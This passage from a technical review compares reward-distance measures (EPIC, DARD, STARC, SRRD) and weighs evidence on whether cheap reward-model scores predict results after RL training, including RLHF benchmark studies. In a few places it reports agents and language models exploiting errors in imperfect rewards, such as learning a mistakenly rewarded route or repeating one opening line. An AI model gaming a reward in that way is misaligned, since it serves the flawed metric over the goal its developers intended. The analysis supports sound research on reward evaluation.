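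Even with a correct Σ, the distance doesn't show whether two preferences lie in the same weight region. With Σ equal to the identity, treasure weights of 0.58 and 0.35 are 0.22 apart but both select policy B, while weights of 0.31 and 0.29 are 0.02 apart but select different policies.

### Rewards for impossible moves

In the example with the doors, EPIC averages over every pair of places, including a jump from the start straight to the treasure. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is unreliable for such moves. A household robot never teleports across a room during training, so its learned reward for that move could be anything.

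Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic moves. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Now S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The last term pairs S′ with S″, so it can still include impossible moves, but these tend to be much closer to possible ones. The form still removes shaping.

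Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. "Noisy if impossible" is a reward that they wrote by hand. It is a shaped version of the true reward for possible moves, and random noise for impossible ones. The distances use random moves as the coverage distribution:

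| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Trained agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Noisy if impossible | 0.64 | 0.00 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to reward labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Noisy if impossible | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
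| Reacher | Fitted to reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Fitted to comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In the Bouncing Balls environment, EPIC placed good learned rewards about as far from the true reward as unrelated ones. Wulfe and colleagues attributed this to EPIC comparing rewards on impossible moves, which the learned rewards had not been trained on. When they added such moves to one reward's training, its EPIC distance fell from 0.69 to 0.01, which supports their explanation.

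DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly in both environments, but its distances are hard to interpret. In Reacher, an increase in distance from 0.05 to 0.06 goes with a loss of 50 points. In Bouncing Balls, a learned reward at a distance of 0.11 trained a better agent than the true reward did. So an observer couldn't set a threshold in one environment and use it in the other.

DARD also requires the environment to stay roughly the same after the test, whereas EPIC's use of impossible moves is meant to allow for changes. DARD is sensitive to noise when nearby moves all have similar rewards, a problem Wulfe and colleagues found in the point maze, where the reward changes smoothly and each step is short.

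The objection matters less for preference inference, because the observer knows the objectives' rewards and doesn't have to learn them from data. But a hand-written rule can still give a strange reward for an impossible move, such as collecting a treasure from across the map. DARD's canonical form is also linear, so the same formula for ρ works if the observer calculates Σ from DARD's canonical rewards.

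### Bounding regret from above and below

The distance between two reward functions should be small when mistaking one for the other does little harm, and large when it can do a lot. EPIC guarantees only part of this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances, called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics, that guarantee both properties.

A STARC metric has three ingredients:

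1. A linear canonical form c that removes shaping and also any redistribution of reward among the random outcomes of an action. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. A norm n, which measures the size of the canonical reward. Dividing by it removes differences in scale.
3. A way m to measure the distance between the two rescaled rewards. It must agree with some norm to within constant factors.

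EPIC and DARD don't qualify because their canonical forms remove only shaping. For example, if a current carries the submarine left or right with equal probability, a reward of +100 for one direction and −100 for the other has the same effect as a reward of 0 for both, but EPIC gives the two reward functions different canonical forms.

Skalse and colleagues' main example of a suitable form is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

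c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

The expectation is over the states S′ that can follow the action. V(s) is the expected return from s under any fixed policy, such as acting at random. The observer has to evaluate this policy but doesn't have to find an optimal one.

Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected return under the true and inferred rewards. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because the inferred reward ranks π₂ at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC metric d, there is a constant U such that

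J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

The left side is the true loss from the switch. The quantity in brackets is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. They call this property soundness. They also prove completeness, meaning that there is a constant L > 0 such that some switch of this kind loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any two distances with both properties agree to within constant factors.

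EPIC has neither property in this sense. Its regret bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ by only one point. The bound could then allow for a loss of a thousand points, although the largest possible loss is one. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically, and so can DARD if the rewards differ only on impossible moves. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when Skalse and colleagues wrote their paper.

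The worst case for STARC metrics covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. Suppose the submarine's true weight on treasure is 0.31 and the inferred weight is 0.59. Both weights select policy B, so the usual regret is zero. But a switch from policy A to policy C would look like an improvement under the inferred weight, while under the true weight it would lose 2.80 of the 2.90 points that separate the best and worst of the three policies. With an inferred weight of 0.29, the worst such switch is from B to A, which loses only 0.10. A STARC metric has to reflect the risk of the larger loss, even though a "first train then compare" (FTTC) test would find a perfect match.

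Skalse and colleagues compared the distances with the regret between optimal policies on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with the same norm. The choice of norm could matter far more than the choice of canonical form. One version of EPIC with different norms had a correlation of only 0.052.

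VAL was less precise in Reacher, where it was estimated from samples. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.90. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71, so the order was right. Someone with only one inferred reward and a score of 0.90 wouldn't know whether that reward was perfect.

### Tests and successors since 2025

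Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, criticise STARC for bringing back some of the computation it was supposed to avoid. STARC has to evaluate a policy, which takes an iterative calculation and, in a large environment, requires training a neural network. This criticism matters less for preference inference. The value function for a weighted sum of objectives is the same weighted sum of their individual value functions, so the observer needs only one value function per objective, however many preferences there are to compare.

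Nyanhongo and colleagues are concerned about missing data. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the observer has only the rewards that were recorded, most of the averages in EPIC's canonical form have gaps. In an example with eight states, they added random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times. The canonical reward for a given move should have been the same each time. It was when all transitions were available, but when 77% of them were missing, its standard deviation was 7.36.

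Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the canonical form so that shaping cancels without full coverage. It was tested by inferring rewards from the behaviour of different agents and then identifying each agent from the most similar rewards. The test used four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including a strategy game and hospital records. Averaged over the 28 combinations, accuracy was 67.3% with plain correlation and no canonical form, 69.9% with EPIC, 70.0% with DARD and 73.6% with SRRD. SRRD's improvement is modest, and plain correlation did nearly as well as EPIC.

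*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging results for EPIC. It examines four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, on ten tasks from the MT10 benchmark and four simulated-body tasks. On MT10, the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reference reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the designed rewards, the distance was almost unrelated to the benchmark score, with a pooled rank correlation of −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on the other tasks.

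This doesn't contradict the regret bound, which concerns return under the reference reward, not a separate benchmark score. The test also included only the best reward from each round and sampled moves from a competent policy, so it could have missed Mirage-like errors elsewhere. Still, the result fits those from the point maze. EPIC can distinguish a sensible reward from a bad one, but an observer shouldn't use it to choose between several sensible ones.

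Recent papers still report EPIC distances, but they may not all calculate them the same way. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the EPIC distance to the true reward to compare methods for demonstrators with several goals. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) also reports an "EPIC distance", but its printed formula correlates the predicted and true rewards directly, without first converting them to a canonical form. If the calculation follows that formula, harmless shaping counts as an error, and the figures aren't comparable with other EPIC distances.

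### Where does the reference reward come from?

All these tests of accuracy need a reward that experimenters accept as correct. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define several measures against the true reward, from a weak one that only checks the best action to a strong one that compares the whole reward function.

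The need for the true weights is the main limit for preference inference, because a portfolio manager who could supply them wouldn't need anyone to infer them. "First train then compare" (FTTC) requires less from the manager, since it compares an agent with recorded trades, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires only a ranking of trajectories.

A benchmark's designers can sometimes replace the true reward with a proxy built from a large set of human data. If someone has established that the proxy lies within 0.05 of the true reward, then a candidate within 0.10 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models, using a "gold" reward model as the reference. It standardises the rewards and compares how they are distributed over 2,000 unseen instructions. Comparing distributions alone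 can miss serious disagreements, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three answers have the same distribution as scores of 3, 2 and 1.

Without a reference reward, distances can still show whether several inferred rewards agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods produce, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using distances to check whether an iterative search has converged, so that the search can skip some of its training. But agreement is weak evidence that the rewards are right if the methods share an assumption. For example, if they all assume an optimal demonstrator, a clumsy one may mislead them all in the same way.

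## When is retraining still worth its price?

Retraining is worthwhile when an agent is going to act on the inferred preference, because a score computed without retraining can't show what the agent will do. It is rarely worthwhile in every round of a search. Lu and colleagues made this compromise in their household energy study, training a new agent only for each final answer.

### Three households, three trainings

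Each simulated household runs its washing machine for two hours a day, at times set by a rule. The comfort reward counts only washing between midnight and 7 am, with 2 points for the first hour and 1 for the second. The cost reward is minus ten times the price of the electricity drawn from the grid.

| Rule | Washing times | Inferred weights (cost, comfort) | Household's totals | Agent's totals |
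|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 2–4 am | (0.26, 0.74) | (-22.75, 18) | (-22.22, 17) |
| Low cost | 10–11 am, 2–3 pm | (0.79, 0.21) | (-22.15, 0) | (-20.40, 0) |
| Mixture | 6–7 am, 10–11 am | (0.44, 0.56) | (-22.09, 12) | (-21.64, 14) |

The schedules can be inferred from the comfort totals. The test data run from midnight on 1 May to midnight on 7 May, so the "week" has six days and the maximum total is 18, at 3 points a day. The comfort agent scored 17, so it washed for both hours in the early morning on five days and for only one hour on the other. The agents also trained on one of the six days, which makes the test slightly easier.

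Lu and colleagues set no threshold, so it is unclear whether the retrained agents match closely enough. A tolerance of one point of comfort would accept the comfort agent and reject the mixture agent, which is two points off. They also don't say how many seeds they used, so readers can't tell whether a second agent trained on (0.44, 0.56) would have scored 14 again, or 9. The prices and background loads come from real data, but the rules don't account for the fact that a real household might wash on impulse or skip a day.

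They also trained no agents on other weights as controls, so a match may mean only that many different weights lead to similar totals. But the three agents can serve as controls for one another. If the inferred weights are right and the training worked, each agent should score higher than the other two under its own weights.

Whether they do depends on a unit. Lu and colleagues call the totals cumulative rewards but also give the cost in dollars, and the cost reward is ten times the dollar cost. The weights on comfort for which each agent does best are:

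| If the cost totals are in | Low-cost agent | Mixture agent | Comfort agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.66 | above 0.66 |
| Reward units | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.16 | above 0.16 |

The inferred weights on comfort are 0.21, 0.56 and 0.74. Each weight falls in its own agent's range, as it should, if the totals are in dollars, but all three fall in the comfort agent's range if the totals are in reward units. In that second case, a well-trained agent would have washed in the early morning under all three preferences, and the other two agents would have resembled their households only because they had learned badly.

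The close fit makes it more likely that the unit is dollars, but doesn't prove it. If the unit is dollars, there would also be no reason to suspect that the comfort agent was poorly trained, because under its weights the 0.53 dollars it saved would be worth 1.38 and the point of comfort it lost only 0.74.

The printed rewards include no penalty for leaving the laundry unwashed, so unless the simulator forces the machine to run, the cheapest policy is never to wash. The low-cost agent paid 1.75 less than its household, and we would need to see its schedule, not just the totals, to tell whether it ran the machine at cheaper hours or skipped some washes.

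### How can a good score lead to a bad policy?

A score computed without retraining is usually an average over runs that already exist. An agent in training looks for new runs and settles on whatever behaviour gets the highest reward, including behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) cites Fluri and colleagues, among other theorists, for negative results about optimising imperfect rewards.

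A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose a method learns a utility for every route the submarine can take, and let ε be its average error over the recorded runs. The agent trained on this utility picks the route with the highest learned value, while another route is truly best. Let d be the share of recorded runs that follow the rarer of these two routes. The agent's loss can't exceed the sum of the errors on the two routes, so

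loss ≤ ε / d

A small average error guarantees a small loss if both routes are common in the data, but no fixed average error guarantees a small loss if one of them is rare enough.

For example, suppose time and treasure count equally, so that policy B is best with a utility of 2. The learned utility is right for every route except one through a cave full of rocks, which has a true utility of −20 but a learned utility of 5. One recorded run in 1,000 goes through the cave. The average error is only 0.025, and at most 0.2% of pairs of runs are ranked in the wrong order. But an agent trained on this learned utility would go through the cave every time and score 22 points less per run than policy B.

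Preference inference is less exposed to this problem because the observer already knows the reward for each objective and can't get the value of a cave wrong. But the list may still leave out an objective, such as clean laundry, and no score computed from the listed objectives can detect the omission. An agent that gains from ignoring the missing objective will often do so, so retraining can reveal the omission, but only if someone watches what the agent does as well as adding up its returns.

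### Evidence from language models

The best measurements of how well scores computed without retraining predict behaviour after training come from language models, where developers face the same choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They can test the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons in minutes or train a whole language model on it.

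Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did both for nine reward models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked a better and a worse answer for each prompt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

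Five of the nine trained models ended with a higher rating than the original, the best by 38 points, and the other four ended slightly lower, within the margin of error. Frick and colleagues report no computing time but call the full procedure "prohibitively expensive" and say its cost limited them to nine models.

Their best scores computed without retraining correlated with the votes at 0.77. RewardBench, the older standard benchmark, correlated negatively. Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the votes best, and a reward model's weakest category was usually more informative than its average. They suggest this is because a language model in training can exploit any weak area.

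With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many scores with the same nine outcomes, which makes the best score look better than it would on new models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 17 language models in *RewardBench 2* with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly generates answers and adjusts the model according to their scores. Each training run took two days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), or 768 GPU-hours. Their benchmark takes about eight minutes to test a reward model with 8 billion parameters. If the test runs on one GPU, one training run uses as much computing as about 5,800 tests.

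For choosing the best of 16 finished answers, which involves no training, the benchmark predicted results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For PPO, the picture was very different. The original language model averaged 54.1 on the final tasks, and the trained ones scored as follows:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Final score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the language model | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
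| Matched, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

In these figures, the correlation between the benchmark and the final score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It falls to −0.72 when the three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled are excluded. The benchmark is therefore reliable for identifying a terrible reward model but misleading for choosing among the rest.

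A developer who took the highest score would have chosen the reward model at 72.9. It produced the worst result of the remaining 14, with an improvement 94% smaller than the best one's. Malik and colleagues attribute most of this to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model it trains. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

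### Results from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the gap. They study policy gradient methods, which make an answer more likely if it scores above the model's current average. In the simplest version of their theory, the push on an answer is

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, for an average reward of −0.62. Training pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the model moves towards the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward function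 wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the push towards it becomes slightly negative, and the model can move directly towards the best answer.

An error in the reward can therefore speed up learning. The same could happen to the submarine if treasure B is easy to find and C is hard to find. An agent that correctly prefers C may get stuck on B, while an agent that wrongly gives B no value may reach C. A short retraining test would then rank the wrong preference higher.

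Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair, for 156 training runs in total. They adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore mistakes that are unlikely to do harm, such as a wrong order among answers that all score below the model's average. The adjusted score usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so these figures don't measure human satisfaction directly.

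*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained by the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of the time.

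They also trained language models with unfinished versions of one reasoning judge. Training with a version that had 79.2% accuracy produced better models than training with a later one that had 82.3%.

These results come with large reservations. The ratings come from a third judge, which agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of the original story pairs. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of outputs, the models trained by the immediate judges won only 42. The researchers didn't repeat the training runs with new seeds. One of the winning models began 94% of its stories with the same line, which the ratings alone would not have revealed.

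Better scores that don't require retraining may come closer to predicting its results. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between a judge's accuracy and the performance of a language model trained with it, but 0.947 when the score also includes a check of the judge's reasoning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise claims to predict trained performance better than earlier benchmarks. Neither result removes the dependence on the training set-up that Malik and colleagues found.

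None of these experiments tests preference weights directly. Language-model developers mainly want good behaviour, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. An observer who infers preferences, however, may want the weights themselves. The language-model results therefore support a final training check, but they don't show how often scores that take little compute would fail in a problem like the submarine's.

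### A staged design

A search of 50 rounds with five seeds per round takes 250 trainings. Training only the final candidate and one control, with five seeds each, takes 10. The procedure could look like this:

1. Set some of the demonstrations aside before the search begins.
2. Score the candidates cheaply in every round, for example by how well they predict comparisons that the demonstrator has made.
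3. Choose the best candidate, and a control that scores almost as well but should lead to different behaviour.
4. Write down the measure of distance and the threshold.
5. Train five agents on each of the two weight vectors, and compare their returns with the demonstrations from step 1.
6. Watch some of the runs.

If each training took as many GPU-hours as those of Malik and colleagues, this would reduce the total from 192,000 GPU-hours to 7,680. For agents like those in the energy study, which trained for 20,000 episodes each, it would reduce the total from 5 million episodes to 200,000.

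The scores that take less compute may also require some training, because calculating them involves comparing runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the true reward, which an observer of a real person doesn't have. The observer could instead save runs from agents trained on a few widely spaced preferences. Five such agents would bring the total to 15 trainings.

Five seeds per weight vector are enough to make a clear result convincing. If the two weight vectors were equivalent, all five candidate agents would end up closer to the demonstrator than every control agent only once in 252 times by chance. With three seeds each, this would happen once in 20 times, and with two seeds, once in six.

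The choice of control matters as much as the number of seeds. Suppose the submarine's demonstrator follows B and the scores that take little compute favour a treasure weight of 0.45. A control at 0.55 also leads to B, so it will match the demonstrator equally well, and the observer learns only that the test can't separate the two weights. A control at 0.65 leads to C, so the test could reject one of the weights. In the energy study, if the costs are in dollars, a good control for the comfort household would be a comfort weight of about 0.6, just across the border from the inferred 0.74.

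The four possible results call for different responses:

- If only the candidate matches, the observer can accept it over the control, though not over every other weight vector.
- If both match, the observer needs a different control or a different environment.
- If only the control matches, the cheap scores have misled the search, and the observer should find out why before using them again.
- If neither matches, the agents may have trained badly, the demonstrator may be imperfect, or an objective may be missing. Checking the agents' utility against the demonstrator's under the same weights helps identify failed training.

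With real users, the observer can add a blind comparison like the one on Chatbot Arena. A household could compare a week's schedule from a candidate agent with one from a control agent, without knowing which is which, and choose the one it prefers. This would reveal a missing objective even if the returns matched.

### What does the saving give up?

The main loss from screening candidates without retraining is that a good candidate with a poor score never gets a training run. In Malik and colleagues' data, the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores all produced poor results, and the fourth came within a point of the best. The model that gave the best result ranked thirteenth. A developer who trained only the top candidate would have learned that it was bad, but not which ones were better.

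Training agents on a shortlist of candidates reduces this risk. Four candidates and a control, each trained with five seeds, require 25 training runs, which is still a tenth of the full search. The observer should choose candidates that differ in some important way, because if one of four nearly identical weight vectors fails, the others probably will too.

The search also lacks the feedback that methods such as MWAL get from each trained agent, since the staged design provides it only at the end. If the candidate fails, another search and check take 10 more trainings, or five if the old control is still useful. The observer could run 25 complete checks before reaching 250 trainings, but each would need fresh demonstrations, because reusing old ones would gradually make the final test part of the search.

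Skipping repeated training also loses information about how far the weights can move without changing the agent's behaviour. Fifty rounds at different weights show where the behaviour changes. Two weight vectors alone show almost nothing about this. An observer who needs a range of weights instead of a single answer should run the extra trainings near the suspected borders, or use a weight-conditioned agent to find the borders first.

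Skipping retraining may not save enough to justify these losses in an environment as small as Convex Deep Sea Treasure, where an observer can train an agent on every weight vector in the grid.
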